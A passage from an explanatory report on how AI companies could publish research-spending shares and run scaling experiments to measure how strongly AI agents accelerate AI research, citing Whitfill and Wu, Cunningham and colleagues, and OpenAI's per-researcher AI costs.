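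Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experimental compute, data and the compute that runs AI agents. If a company minimises its costs, these shares give the weight of each input. With several years of shares and prices, researchers could run a better version of Whitfill and Wu's regression.

The share spent on running agents would also give a second estimate of the response that Cunningham and colleagues put at 9 percent. In their model, the response equals this share multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3, which measures how far a more capable model can replace extra copies of a weaker one. For a response of 9 percent, agents would have to account for 30 to 60 percent of research spending, and for 15 percent, at least half. Cunningham and colleagues believe the share is still low. If so, the spending data would imply a weaker loop than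 the engineers' reports do.

However, OpenAI's November figures suggest that the share is growing. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but it may no longer be small compared with a researcher's pay.

None of these measurements would show whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, the assumption on which Whitfill and Wu's two opposite estimates differ. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this with scaling experiments, in which researchers find improvements with small training runs and then check how many still work in large ones. If most do, raw compute is the better measure of the input. They also want controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better data. Universities could run the data tests on small models, but only a handful of companies have enough compute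 to check whether an improvement still works in the largest models.
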